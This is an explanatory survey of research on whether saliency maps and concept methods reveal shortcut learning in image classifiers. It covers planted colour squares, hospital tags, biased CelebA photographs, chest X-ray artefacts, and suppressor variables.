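Bang and colleagues first tested their scores on a shortcut they had planted in MNIST, a collection of small pictures of handwritten digits, white on black. They added a 5-by-5-pixel coloured square to the top left corner of each picture and made two versions of the dataset. In one, each digit has its own colour, with red for 0, orange for 1 and so on, while in the other the colours are random. They trained a small convolutional network on each version. G was the white pixels of the digit, and S came from plain gradients.

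| Network trained with | Accuracy, matching colours | Accuracy, random colours | Top pixel on the digit | Top pixel in the square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching colours | 99.6% | 46.1% | 4.8% | 93.7% |
| Random colours | 98.1% | 98.1% | 69.9% | 0% |

On pictures with matching colours, the network that learned the shortcut is slightly more accurate than the other. The researchers measured the pointing score for the digit on the same pictures, and it differs clearly between the two networks. Mean IoU with the digit also differs clearly, at 0.087 for the shortcut network and 0.294 for the other.

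Bang and colleagues stress that an analyst could find this fault without suspecting the square, because they only need to annotate the digit. This is an advantage over testing on random colours, which requires knowing what to randomize. The low score shows only that the top pixel is usually outside the digit. To confirm where it is, the researchers annotated the square instead and measured again on the pictures with random colours.

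The top pixel can be in the square even when the colour didn't decide the answer, and the pointing score doesn't distinguish these cases. The shortcut network got 46.1% of the randomly coloured pictures right, while a network that used only colour would get about 10%. The top pixel lay outside the square in just 6.3% of these pictures. Even if the network classified all of those correctly, it must have been right on at least 42% of the pictures whose top pixel was in the square, so the shape of the digit evidently still affected many of its answers.

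The other network had only the digit to learn from, yet its top pixel missed the digit in 30% of pictures. One likely reason is that empty space also helps to identify a digit. Filling the gaps on the left of a 3 would turn it into an 8, so the gradient can be large at a black pixel that G leaves out. About 70% may therefore be the highest score a sound network can reach on this task with this method and this G.

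Overlap can also detect the shortcut in this experiment because the colour is outside the digit. If the researchers had coloured the digit itself, a network that used only colour could still have had its top pixel on the digit every time. Bang and colleagues recognize this problem in ordinary photographs, where a model might identify apples only by their colour because nearly all the apples in its training pictures were red.

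### Hair colour and smiles

CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs with labels such as "smiling" and "blond hair". According to Bang and colleagues, people with black hair in the collection are more likely to be smiling than people with blond hair. They exaggerated this link by choosing photographs so that smiling people with black hair and unsmiling people with blond hair outnumbered the opposite combinations by 100 to 1 in training and 10 to 1 in testing. They trained one ResNet-50 on this biased set and another on a set with equal numbers of all four combinations. They used Grad-CAM to compute S, and defined G as a region around the mouth, based on two points marking the mouth's corners.

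| Network trained on | Accuracy, biased test | Accuracy, balanced test | Top pixel on the mouth | Mean IoU with the mouth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased photographs | 93.6% | 66.2% | 0% | 0.005 |
| Balanced photographs | 91.8% | 92.4% | 26.3% | 0.175 |

A network that looked only at hair would be right on ten of every eleven photographs in the biased test, or 91%, so the biased network's 93.6% is less impressive than it seems. Its accuracy on each combination shows the fault directly, at more than 99% on the two common combinations but only 15.0% and 47.0% on the two rare ones.

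Finding the problem this way requires someone to think of hair colour and label it. The mouth score requires neither, and a score of zero looks like an obvious warning. But a low score on its own might also lead a developer to reject a sound model. The balanced network performed about equally well on all four combinations, yet its top pixel was on the mouth in only about a quarter of photographs.

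Bang and colleagues suggest that this network often used the cheeks and eyes, which also change when a person smiles. The measurement may also contribute. Grad-CAM's maps are coarse, so the "top pixel" is the peak of a blurred patch that may be taller than the mouth. The 2016 paper counted misses of up to 15 pixels as hits because some of the maps it compared were just as coarse. The formula in *Explanation Alignment* has no such margin, so a peak just above the upper lip counts as a miss.

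### Three smile models and five parts of the face

The researchers then trained three more networks on the balanced photographs, all in the same way, and compared the networks' top pixels with outlines of five parts of the face. The percentages show how often the top pixel fell in each part.

| Model | Accuracy | Hair | Eyes | Mouth | Nose | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 93% | 0.1% | 0% | 84.0% | 2.0% | 99.4% |
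| B | 92% | 0.2% | 2.4% | 0.2% | 54.3% | 100.0% |
| C | 93% | 0.2% | 1.3% | 39.0% | 29.8% | 99.9% |

The skin outline includes the other facial features, so the last column overlaps with the columns for the eyes, mouth and nose. In about 43% of photographs, model B's top pixel lay outside all four smaller parts, in areas such as the cheeks and chin.

These results weaken the earlier comparison. Model B's mouth score is practically the same as that of the network that had learned to use hair colour, even though B was trained on balanced photographs and its top pixel was almost never on hair. The mouth outlines and test photographs differ somewhat between the two experiments, but those differences can hardly explain a range from 0.2% to 84%. Networks trained in the same way can evidently differ by more than the 26 points that separated the biased network from the balanced one. With only one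 network of each kind, we can't conclude from the mouth scores that the bias caused the difference. Training several networks on each set would show how much the two groups' scores overlap.

Whether any of the three models is misaligned depends on the choice of G. If G is the mouth, B fails almost completely. If G is the skin, all three are nearly perfect, but that test is too easy, because a network that judged smiles by the shape of the chin would also pass. A fairer G would combine the parts that people can use to recognize a smile, such as the mouth, the cheeks and the corners of the eyes. Nobody in this study measured which parts those are, but a researcher could find out by covering parts of each face and asking people whether the person is smiling.

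Whether B's use of the nose is legitimate also depends on what it detects there. A smile widens the nostrils and deepens the folds beside them, so the nose and its surroundings contain real evidence. They could also contain an accidental cue, such as lighting that is common in posed photographs. The pointing score is the same whichever cue B uses. Photographs of the same people smiling and not smiling, under the same light, would help show which it is.

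The intended use also matters. Bang and colleagues suggest that if people are likely to be wearing masks, a developer may prefer a model that relies on features other than the mouth. Model B would be a poor choice for that purpose, though, because most masks also cover the nose. They also mention that a developer may want to require a model to rely on the mouth when predicting emotion for people with facial paralysis. Neither preference follows from accuracy, so measuring the models against several parts of the face is useful even when no single part is the right one.

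### 195 ImageNet models

To find out what affects the scores in ordinary use, Bang and colleagues computed them for 195 networks trained on ImageNet, with the bounding box as G. They used plain gradients for all 195, and also Grad-CAM for the 150 with convolutional layers.

Mean IoU depended heavily on the saliency method, ranging from 0 to 0.2 with plain gradients and from 0.1 to 0.6 with Grad-CAM. Transformers also scored lower than convolutional networks. The researchers warn against comparing scores across the two kinds of network, because transformers work on patches and their gradients therefore form scattered blocks. They don't conclude that transformers use worse evidence.

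Mean IoU and the pointing game ranked the networks in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.902. Bang and colleagues therefore call the two measures interchangeable for comparing models, though this holds better across the whole collection than for a particular pair. For example, the transformer CaiT-S24 had a lower IoU than the convolutional network ResNeSt-269 (0.05 against 0.07) but a higher pointing score (51% against 45%). Part of the overall correlation may come from architecture, if transformers tend to do worse than convolutional networks on both measures.

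Accuracy predicted neither score well. Three convolutional networks with accuracies of 81% to 82% had mean IoUs of 0.35, 0.47 and 0.57. A small network designed for phones was 63% accurate, but its top pixel fell inside the box in 78% of photographs, compared with 45% for ResNeSt-269, which was 85% accurate.

The small network's high score may be due more to the boxes than to the evidence it uses. Bang and colleagues note that ImageNet's annotations tend to cover large regions, and *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* found that 11,221 of the roughly 50,000 validation photographs have a box that covers more than 160 of the 196 patches that a transformer divides the picture into. In those photographs, a random pixel would fall in the box at least four times out of five. The score for always pointing at the centre would show how much of the 78% is due to the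 boxes.

*Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) used a different kind of human evidence. Players of an online game had clicked on the parts of ImageNet photographs that they thought would help a partner recognize the object. The players favoured animals' faces and the parts that show what an object is for, such as the blade of a shovel. The researchers correlated these click maps with gradient maps from 84 networks. They then divided the result by the correlation between two groups of players (0.66), so that 100% would mean a network's maps matched the players' maps as closely as the two groups' maps matched each other.

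DenseNet-121 had the highest agreement, at 38%. Among networks more accurate than DenseNet-121, agreement fell as accuracy rose, and the most accurate, a ConvNeXt, scored 22%. One control used the average of all the click maps, which is brightest near the centre, for every photograph. Only 42 of the 84 networks did better.

The decline could partly reflect a change in how gradient maps look, since many newer networks have different designs. However, Fel and colleagues report the same trade-off in an experiment where 199 people saw only some of the clicked pixels in a picture and had to decide quickly whether it showed an animal. Their networks date from 2022 or earlier, so we can't tell from these results whether the trend has continued.

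Bang and colleagues also checked whether the scores predict how well a network adapts to a new task. They trained a simple classifier on each network's internal values, using one example of each of the 100 categories in CIFAR-100. Its performance did not correlate with the network's explanation alignment on ImageNet. Using the right evidence may not help a network to generalize, or the test may have been unsuitable. CIFAR-100 pictures are tiny and usually show a single object, so relying on backgrounds would do little to reduce performance. The composite photographs in ImageNet-9 would be a more demanding test.

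### Scoring transformers by leaving out patches

Gradients work poorly for transformers, so for these networks the patch study removes one patch at a time and records how far the network's confidence in the correct label falls. It then divides the largest fall from a patch outside the bounding box by the largest fall from a patch inside it. A ratio above 1 means that the most influential patch lies outside the box. This measure resembles the pointing game, but it also shows how much larger the outside patch's effect is. The study leaves out the photographs whose boxes fill most of the picture.

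It compared three transformers with the same architecture but different training, on 26,317 photographs that all three classified correctly. The average ratio was 0.64 for ordinary training with labels, 0.68 for MAE, which first learns to fill in missing parts of pictures, and 0.35 for DINO, which first learns without labels by matching its outputs for different views of a picture. As with the smile models, models with the same architecture can rely on different parts of the picture.

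Object size also affects this ratio. For the network trained with labels, it averaged 0.88 when the box covered at most 40 patches and 0.51 when it covered more than 120. Networks may well use more context when an object is small, but the ratio would be higher for small boxes even if influence were random. A small box leaves more patches outside than inside, and the largest of many values tends to exceed the largest of a few.

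The categories with the highest ratios were "space bar", "ping-pong ball" and "puck". The researchers looked through several hundred photographs with high ratios and found various causes. Some objects were hardly bigger than one patch. In sports photographs, the networks often relied on the players. Some annotations were inconsistent. For rapeseed, one box surrounds a few plants and another surrounds the whole field. In other photographs, the influential patches lay on a watermark, which is much clearer evidence of a shortcut. A high average for a category is a good reason to look at its photographs, but it doesn't show what caused it.

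### Comparing models with each other

All of these scores require someone to mark the evidence. That is difficult for a chest X-ray if the shortcut is the patient's sex, which networks can detect from signs spread over much of the picture. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) introduces OSCAR, a method that needs no marked regions. It compares the model under test with a baseline that learns the same task from data in which the suspected attribute is balanced, and with a model that learns to predict the attribute itself.

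The method divides every picture into the same regions, such as the squares of a grid. For each model, it ranks each picture's regions by average saliency, then takes each region's median rank over the test set. If the test model relies on a shortcut linked to sex, its ranking should resemble that of the model that predicts sex.

Some resemblance is harmless, because most models of faces pay more attention to the face than to the corners of the picture. OSCAR therefore removes what the baseline can explain. It fits a straight line that predicts the test model's ranks from the baseline's, does the same for the attribute model, and correlates what is left over:

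ρ = Σ (z_test × z_attribute) / (n − 1)

Here n is the number of regions, and each z is a region's leftover, rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose the jaw's predicted importance rank, based on the baseline, is 40th for both of the other models, but its actual rank is 10th for the test model and 8th for the attribute model. Both leftovers are strongly negative, so their product is positive and the jaw raises ρ. Mapping the products shows which regions the two models unexpectedly share.

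Achara and colleagues tried this on CelebA, where the task was to recognize blond hair and the suspected attribute was gender. The test model's training set contained 4,975 blond women and 4,975 men who weren't blond, but only 25 blond men and 25 women who weren't blond. The correlation was between 0.85 and 0.97, depending on the network and how the picture was divided. It was between 0.76 and 0.92 for chest X-rays in which excess fluid around the lungs was linked to sex, and 0.89 for brain scans in which Alzheimer's disease was linked to sex.

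As the researchers added more of the rare combinations to the training data, accuracy on the worst-served group rose and the correlation fell, towards zero for the X-rays and below zero for the faces. This is good evidence that the correlation tracks the strength of the shortcut. A common alternative is to test whether a simple classifier can read the attribute from a network's internal values, but a network can contain information about gender without using it to judge hair. This test failed to track the shortcut's strength on CelebA, where gender was almost as easy to read from the balanced ResNet-50 as from the biased one (AUC 0.972 against 0.982).

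In the biased hair models, the maps highlighted the lower part of the face. The researchers tested these regions by weakening their contribution inside the network and strengthening the contribution of regions the baseline favoured. For a ResNet-50, accuracy on the worst-served group rose from 20.8% to 74.8%. Moving the maps' values to the wrong places gave an average accuracy of 21.1%, so the location mattered. The gain was smaller for another network, Inception v3 (17.2% to 38.0%), and the X-ray models showed little or no gain. The researchers chose the strength of the correction using balanced, labelled photographs, which a developer may not have.

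OSCAR can't distinguish two features in the same region. A smile model and a gender model may both rank the mouth highly, one because of its shape and the other because of lipstick. Their agreement would still raise ρ unless the baseline also relied on the mouth. OSCAR also needs roughly aligned pictures, so it is better suited to cropped faces and X-rays than to the varied scenes in ImageNet.

The method also needs a label for the suspected attribute on every training picture. If the test pictures have such labels, a developer can compare accuracy across groups directly, as Bang and colleagues did for hair colour. That comparison is simpler and gives more convincing evidence of a shortcut, but OSCAR also indicates the shortcut's likely location. The mouth score needs no such labels and can flag an attribute nobody has thought of, but as model B shows, it can also give a false alarm.

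## Tags and blurred backgrounds: whether analysts notice an unknown shortcut

A low mouth score can expose a shortcut that nobody suspected, but only after someone has marked the mouth. Analysts often skip the marking, look at explanations for a few pictures, and rely on noticing anything odd. The best-known evidence that this works is in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), the paper that introduced LIME.

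### Wolves, huskies and snow

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately built a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They picked 20 photographs in which every wolf stood on snow and no husky did, and trained a simple model on features from an existing image network. On 60 more photographs, the model predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light area at the bottom of the image, regardless of the animal's colour or pose.

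In "Why Should I Trust You?", 27 graduate students who had all taken a graduate course in machine learning saw ten predictions from a classifier that labeled animals as wolves or huskies. Eight predictions were right. The two errors were a husky on snow, which the model called a wolf, and a wolf without snow, which it called a husky. The students said whether they trusted the model to work in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same pictures with LIME explanations and answered again.

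| Students who | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| trusted the model | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| named snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but part of it may come from looking at the pictures a second time, because no control group answered twice without explanations. The design also made the snow easy to notice. It was visible in about half of the pictures, and both errors suggested that the classifier relied on it. Twelve students suspected it before seeing any explanation.

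*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) still cites the correlation between wolves and snow as a popular example of correlations common in datasets. Ribeiro and colleagues created this correlation by choosing the photographs, so it isn't evidence of how often such correlations arise on their own.

Another experiment in the same paper used a fault already in the data. A classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism relied on clues such as authors' names. It scored 94.0% on test posts but only 57.3% on web pages about the same subjects. A second version, trained after the researchers removed many of these clues, scored 88.6% and 69.0%. Crowd workers who compared explanations of the two models side by side usually picked the second as the better one for real use, although the first scored higher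 on the test posts. However, someone auditing a single model usually has no cleaner version to compare it with.

### Three planted signals

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations reveal a shortcut that the analyst doesn't expect. They used hand X-rays sorted into five stages of bone age, knee X-rays graded for arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They planted one of these signals in the training pictures of a single category:

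- a text tag, such as the hospital initials "MGH" on the hand X-rays of children before puberty;
- a pattern of vertical stripes;
- a blur over the background.

A model trained on such pictures might still ignore the signal, so the researchers measured its effect with a "spurious score". If j is the category with the planted signal, then

spurious score = P(model answers j with the signal | model doesn't answer j without it)

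Suppose a model assigns 100 untagged X-rays to stages other than pre-puberty, and adding the tag to them changes 90 of those answers to "pre-puberty". The model's score is then 0.90. Adebayo and colleagues counted a model as relying on the shortcut if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for every signal and category.

The gap between the cut-offs makes clear which models have the fault, but it excludes models that rely on a tag only some of the time. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) similarly criticizes experiments that plant shortcuts in texts for covering only extreme cases. A method that detects such strong shortcuts may still miss weaker ones.

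### What the saliency maps showed

The researchers compared saliency maps using SSIM, a measure of how alike two images look, with 1 for identical images. They treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. They had three measures:

- **Detection of a known signal.** They compared the shortcut model's map of a picture containing the signal with an ideal map that marks only the signal. A high value is good.
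- **Difference without the signal.** They compared the shortcut model's map with the normal model's map on a picture without the signal. A high value is bad, because an analyst would see nothing unusual.
- **False alarms.** They took the normal model's map of a picture containing the signal and compared it with the shortcut model's map, and also with the ideal map. A high value is bad, because an analyst could blame a model that doesn't use the signal.

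The table gives results for the hand X-rays, using the ideal map for false alarms. SmoothGrad averages the gradients for many noisy copies of a picture. Guided Backprop also uses gradients, but keeps only positive values as it works back through the network.

| Saliency method | Known tag | No tag in the picture | False alarm for the tag | Known blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
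| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.13 |

All four methods marked the tag when the model used it, but they also tended to mark it when the model didn't. On the dog photographs, a normal model's plain gradient map resembled the ideal tag map slightly more than the shortcut model's did (0.76 against 0.71). A highlighted tag in these photographs is therefore almost no evidence that the model uses the tag.

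Guided Backprop looks best in the first column, but it also gave similar maps for the two models on untagged X-rays, and earlier research had found that such maps hardly depend on the network's higher layers. It may mark a tag mainly because the tag has sharp edges. *Feature salience* (2026), which uses watermarks and changes in lightness, concludes more broadly that a feature's prominence affects explanations more than its usefulness for the task does. Other false alarms have a mathematical cause, because a model may need to use a feature unrelated to the label in order to cancel noise.

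The second column is harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps don't reveal an unknown tag, but for three of the methods, the two models' maps were only weakly similar on the paper's scale. Still, an analyst with one model can't make this comparison, and a difference between the maps wouldn't identify a tag as the cause. Two normal models that started from different random weights might also produce maps this different. Comparing normal models would provide the missing baseline.

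### Missing tags and background blur

A saliency map divides importance among the parts of the image the analyst is viewing, so it can't mark a tag on an X-ray that has none. The model may also classify that X-ray from the bones, in which case even a perfectly faithful map would look reassuring.

Suppose 1% of a hospital's X-rays carry the tag. If an analyst inspects 20 chosen at random, there is an 82% chance that none of them has it. The analyst would need to inspect 299 to have a 95% chance of getting at least one tagged X-ray, and would still have to notice the tag. Looking at surprising errors first, such as the husky on snow, could shorten the search.

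An analyst may miss the shortcut even when examining a tagged X-ray. Adebayo and colleagues point out that the analyst also has to ask for an explanation of the category linked to the tag. If that category is pre-puberty, a map explaining the score for "late puberty" may not mark the tag.

A map shows only where the important pixels are, which is a problem for blur as it is for a coloured digit. If a model identifies pugs by a blurred background, a faithful map might highlight the whole background, and an analyst could easily conclude that the model relies on grass or furniture. The map might instead highlight the dog's outline, where sharp and blurred areas meet, and look like a map of a model that recognizes the dog's shape.

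On the blurred pictures, similarity to the ideal map ranged from 0.13 to 0.35 across the methods and datasets. But in an appendix, Adebayo and colleagues also report values of 0.49 to 0.92 for blurred hand X-rays, under an undefined label that seems to refer to the same comparison. The appendix values for the tag are close to those in the main results, so the discrepancy for blur is hard to explain. The case against saliency maps for blur therefore depends more on the argument about location than on these numbers.

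The known-signal results also matter less in practice than they might seem to, because an analyst who suspects a tag can measure its effect directly, without a saliency method. The analyst can paste the tag into other pictures and count how many answers change, as in the spurious score.

### Testing concepts by name

Adebayo and colleagues also tested TCAV, which measures a model's sensitivity to a concept that the analyst chooses. For a hospital tag, the analyst collects pictures with and without tags, then uses a linear model to find a direction in the network's internal values that represents the concept, as in Janizek and colleagues' tests of skin-lesion models. The TCAV score is the fraction of images for which a small move in that direction would raise the model's score for a category such as "pre-puberty".

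When the researchers tested for all three shortcuts, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes but missed the blur. When they tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, they found no significant difference between the shortcut and normal models. Analysts can therefore use TCAV to confirm a visible shortcut only if they already suspect it.

Software can propose the concepts instead. A method called ACE divides pictures into segments and tests groups of similar segments. Adebayo and colleagues found that the segmentation step isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples they tried and was ineffective for stripes and blur.

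They also concluded that TCAV was less prone to false alarms than saliency maps. *ICON decomposition* (2026) tested related concept methods by inserting a microscope lens and a timestamp into skin-cancer images at controlled rates. Linear probes and concept activation vectors, the kind of direction that TCAV uses, flagged artefacts that the model had never learned. The probe's score rose as the lens appeared with melanomas more often in the audit images, probably because the direction for "lens" then partly represents melanoma as well. The paper's own method gave these unlearned artefacts almost no importance.

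The third kind of explanation in Adebayo and colleagues' study ranks training pictures by their influence on a prediction. For a tagged test X-ray, the shortcut model's top-ranked training pictures included more tagged X-rays, but an analyst would see this only by choosing a tagged X-ray. A common measure of such rankings is the share of top-ranked pictures from the same category as the test picture. This share rose for the shortcut models, so an analyst who used it as a sign of quality would prefer the worse model. It rose because tagged training pictures all come from one category, so a model that matches tags also matches categories.

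### Would 200 people deploy the model?

To see how people interpret these explanations, Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 participants to assess dog-breed classifiers. The researchers told one group about possible spurious signals and did not warn the other. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, influential training pictures or only the model's predictions. They rated whether they would recommend deploying the model, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave a reason. The table shows the median ratings.

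| Explanation | Not warned, normal model | Not warned, shortcut model | Warned, normal model | Warned, shortcut model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

The researchers conclude that no explanation led unwarned participants to reject the shortcut model. Among warned participants, only the TCAV group rejected it, and the researchers claim this success only for visible signals.

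The ratings are slightly more favourable to explanations than that conclusion suggests. Unwarned participants gave the shortcut model a median of 3 with any type of explanation and 4 with predictions alone, and the paper marks these results as statistically significant. Participants who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV explanations also rated the shortcut model lower than the normal one. But a 3 is the middle of the scale, so it wouldn't stop a faulty model from being deployed. When the explanation consisted of training pictures, participants also gave the normal model a 3, so their caution had little to do with the fault.

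With TCAV, the warning lowered both models' median ratings by one point, so the gap between them didn't change. The warned group may simply have been stricter. But medians on a five-point scale can hide smaller differences, and the warning didn't make people who saw only predictions stricter about the shortcut model.

About half of the participants had trained a model before, and 52 reported no familiarity with machine learning. People who audit models for a living might do better. But participants judged a single model with an explanation already prepared, and a working auditor would also have to choose which pictures and concepts to examine.

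Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues had reported a similar difficulty with saliency maps in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2018), the paper that introduced TCAV. They trained networks on photographs with captions printed on them, then showed people saliency maps and asked whether the image or the caption mattered more to each network. People answered correctly 52% of the time, against 50% for guessing. They knew both options in advance, so a failure to think of the shortcut can't explain the result.

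In a user study in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), participants learned to predict a classifier's decisions, some with explanations and some without. Uninformative explanations made their predictions worse than having no explanation.

### A classifier in place of the analyst

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) argue that Adebayo and colleagues' measures are hard to interpret. Each kind of explanation needs its own measure of similarity, so an analyst can't compare a value for saliency maps with one for concepts. Even within one kind, very different explanations can get similar scores. On simple pictures of shapes, an ideal set of heatmaps scored 1.000 for detecting a known signal, and heatmaps of random noise scored 0.965.

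This seems to conflict with the earlier paper, which reports that two random images have an SSIM close to zero. The value depends heavily on the images and the kind of noise. A score of 0.65 on hand X-rays is therefore hard to judge without knowing what a random map would score on them.

Cardozo and colleagues replaced the similarity measures with a test that works the same way for every kind of explanation:

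1. Train 100 models that rely on a planted artefact and 100 that don't. The artefact is a small square, a stripe or noise over the whole picture.
2. Generate explanations from 70 models of each kind, and train a second classifier to tell which kind of model an explanation came from.
3. Test the second classifier on explanations from the remaining 60 models. Its accuracy is the method's score, and 50% means that it found nothing useful.

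Random heatmaps now score 51%, and ideal ones score 82%. The ideal ones score below 100% because the two kinds of model produce identical heatmaps for some pictures.

With Integrated Gradients, the classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time on flat shapes and at least 98% of the time on rendered solid objects. It was right 68% to 89% of the time with influential training pictures and 57% to 74% with a concept method. Each range covers all three artefacts. For the solid objects, the classifier identified the models from their heatmaps almost every time, even when the picture had no artefact and came from an unrelated category.

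Cardozo and colleagues conclude that explanations contain a lot of information about a model's reliance on shortcuts, often in a form that people can't see. This is compatible with the user study, in which people had to find the fault by looking. But Cardozo and colleagues didn't test people, so they based their judgement of what people can see on the lack of any obvious sign in the heatmaps.

Their classifier was also trained with information that an auditor doesn't have. The researchers knew which of the 140 training models were faulty, and every faulty one had the same artefact as the faulty models in the test. The shortcut was unknown only in that the classifier was given no description of it. A stricter test would train the classifier on models that rely on a square and test it on models that rely on a stripe. If it still did well, the explanations would contain a general sign of shortcut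 use that software could detect.

### Artefacts in chest X-rays

In *Right for the Wrong Reason*, Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) also compared against a known signal, but more precisely. They took chest X-rays of people with and without an enlarged heart and added a hospital tag, bright vertical lines or a slanting dark area to 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the positive training images. The test images had the same share of artefacts, so the models' accuracy did not reveal the shortcut. Both kinds of model reached an almost perfect AUC when every positive image had the artefact.

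Their main measure, confounder sensitivity, is the share of the artefact's pixels that rank in the top 10% of the saliency map. This is ground truth coverage (GTC) with the artefact as the annotated set, so an artefact that covers more than 10% of the image cannot get a full score. They calculated it only for images where adding or removing the artefact changed the model's answer, so they knew the artefact mattered in each one. A second measure compares the saliency maps of the same image with and without the artefact, which should differ if the model's answer depends on it.

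SHAP did best among the methods that explain an existing model. It scores each patch by its average contribution when combined with different sets of other patches. It worked very well for the tag, which fits inside a patch, but had trouble with the vertical lines. Attri-Net, a classifier that first draws a map for each disease and then bases its prediction on that map, gave the most balanced results. Guided Backprop's sensitivity was similar whether or not the training images had contained the artefact, which agrees with Adebayo and colleagues' finding that it is prone to false alarms.

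Sun and colleagues recommend SHAP for checking an existing model. Their results support using it to confirm a suspected tag, and suggest that the poor results for gradient methods don't apply to every saliency method. But their measures require knowing the artefact's location, and nobody in the study tried to find an artefact by looking at the maps. The researchers say that experiments with people would be the ultimate test.

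### Looking for shortcuts that nobody has named

Achara and colleagues argue that an audit should examine a whole dataset instead of relying on someone inspecting images one at a time. Overlap scores computed across the dataset do this, and several newer methods try to do it without requiring the analyst to name the shortcut.

In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) masked the medically relevant parts of chest X-rays. All the models they trained on the PadChest dataset still did better than chance with every type of mask. This test requires knowing where the legitimate evidence is, but a radiologist can mark that without suspecting any particular artefact. As with the covered skin lesions, the test shows that something else predicts the label, but identifying it takes further work.

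Another approach is to show people patterns that recur across many explanations. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) applied this to sound recordings and found models that used laughter to predict applause. One highlighted burst of laughter could be an accident, but an analyst who hears laughter in many explanations for "applause" has a reason to investigate. The shortcut still has to occur in the recordings, which is more likely in a whole dataset than in a handful of examples. The researchers controlled which correlations their datasets contained, so they could check the findings against known correlations.

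*Hide and Seek* (2026) measures how much a model relies on real concepts, which should fall as the model relies more on a shortcut. The experiment put a coloured block in 0% to 100% of each category's training images, in steps of ten percentage points, and trained a separate classifier at each step. The paper's method tracked the growing reliance on the block, with correlations of 0.85 on CelebA and 0.82 on a collection of everyday scenes. A method based on concept vectors showed the opposite trend, with correlations of −0.84 and −0.28, although the second wasn't statistically significant. A developer with only one model can't compare scores across a series like this, so a low score for real concepts could be hard to recognize as low.

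For texts, *UNMASK* (2026) looks at training examples in which a suspected cue appears without its usual label. Suppose the word "festival" usually appears in positive film reviews. The method counts how often the model wrongly labels negative reviews containing the word as positive. If this happens in 30% of them, compared with 10% of negative reviews without it, the model may be relying on "festival". The two groups of reviews also differ in other ways, so the paper uses this comparison only to choose which cues to test by editing the texts.

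## A feature the model needs although it is unrelated to the label

Some of the false alarms with planted tags occurred because saliency methods marked a tag that the model did not use. A highlighted feature can also look like a false alarm when the model does use it, because a model may need a feature that is unrelated to the label by itself. Such a feature, which statisticians call a suppressor variable, helps the model by cancelling noise in another feature.

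*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives an example from brain recordings. One sensor picks up the brain activity of interest mixed with the heartbeat, and a second picks up only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second reading from the first leaves the brain activity. The best classifier therefore gives both sensors equally large weights. A researcher who treated the weights as a map of the activity would wrongly locate some of it at the second sensor.

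### A case solved by hand

Let the label z be +1 or −1 with equal chance. Let d be noise that is independent of z and follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The model receives two features:

x1 = z + d

x2 = d

The rule x1 − x2 is always right, because (z + d) − d = z. It gives x1 a weight of 1 and x2 a weight of −1.

The values of x2 follow the same distribution for both labels, so no rule based only on x2 can do better than 50%. With x1 alone, the best rule is to predict +1 when x1 is positive and −1 otherwise. If z is +1, this rule fails when d is below −1, which happens 15.9% of the time. If z is −1, it fails when d is above 1, which is equally likely, so the accuracy is about 84%.

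Knowing x1 makes x2 informative. For example, if x1 is 0.5, then either z is +1 and d is −0.5, or z is −1 and d is 1.5, and the value of x2 determines which.

Suppose people mark only x1 as evidence, and the saliency method marks both features because their weights are equally large. GTC is 1, SC is 0.5 and IoU is 0.5. The prediction is correct, so the pattern is context dependent.

Suppressors can produce other patterns too. In a second example from Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, the two classes differ only in x1, but the best linear classifier gives x2 twice the weight of x1. If a cut-off kept only the top feature, the salient set would contain only x2. SC and GTC would both be 0, and the pattern would be "sufficient context", although x2 alone predicts the label no better than guessing.

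### Why x2 is not a shortcut

Although half the salient set lies outside the annotation, an analyst would be wrong to report that the model relies on a shortcut, because a shortcut predicts the label and a classifier given only x2 could not beat chance. Surgical ink beside skin lesions, for example, could be a shortcut. If doctors marked melanomas more often than moles, a classifier given only the ink could beat chance.

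Someone who makes this mistake might try to fix the model by removing x2 from the training data. That would lower the accuracy from 100% to 84% without removing any false link to the label.

The model has a weakness in the connection between the two features. The table shows what happens if the noise changes after training and nobody adjusts the rules.

| Change in deployment | Accuracy of x1 − x2 | Accuracy of x1 alone |
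|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 84% |
| The shared noise doubles in size | 100% | 69% |
| x2 always reads 0 | 84% | 84% |
| The noise in x2 no longer matches the noise in x1 | 76% | 84% |

In the last row, x1 and x2 contain separate noise of the original size, so the subtraction adds noise instead of removing it. More generally, if the two noises have a correlation of r, then

accuracy of x1 − x2 = Φ(1 / √(2 − 2r))

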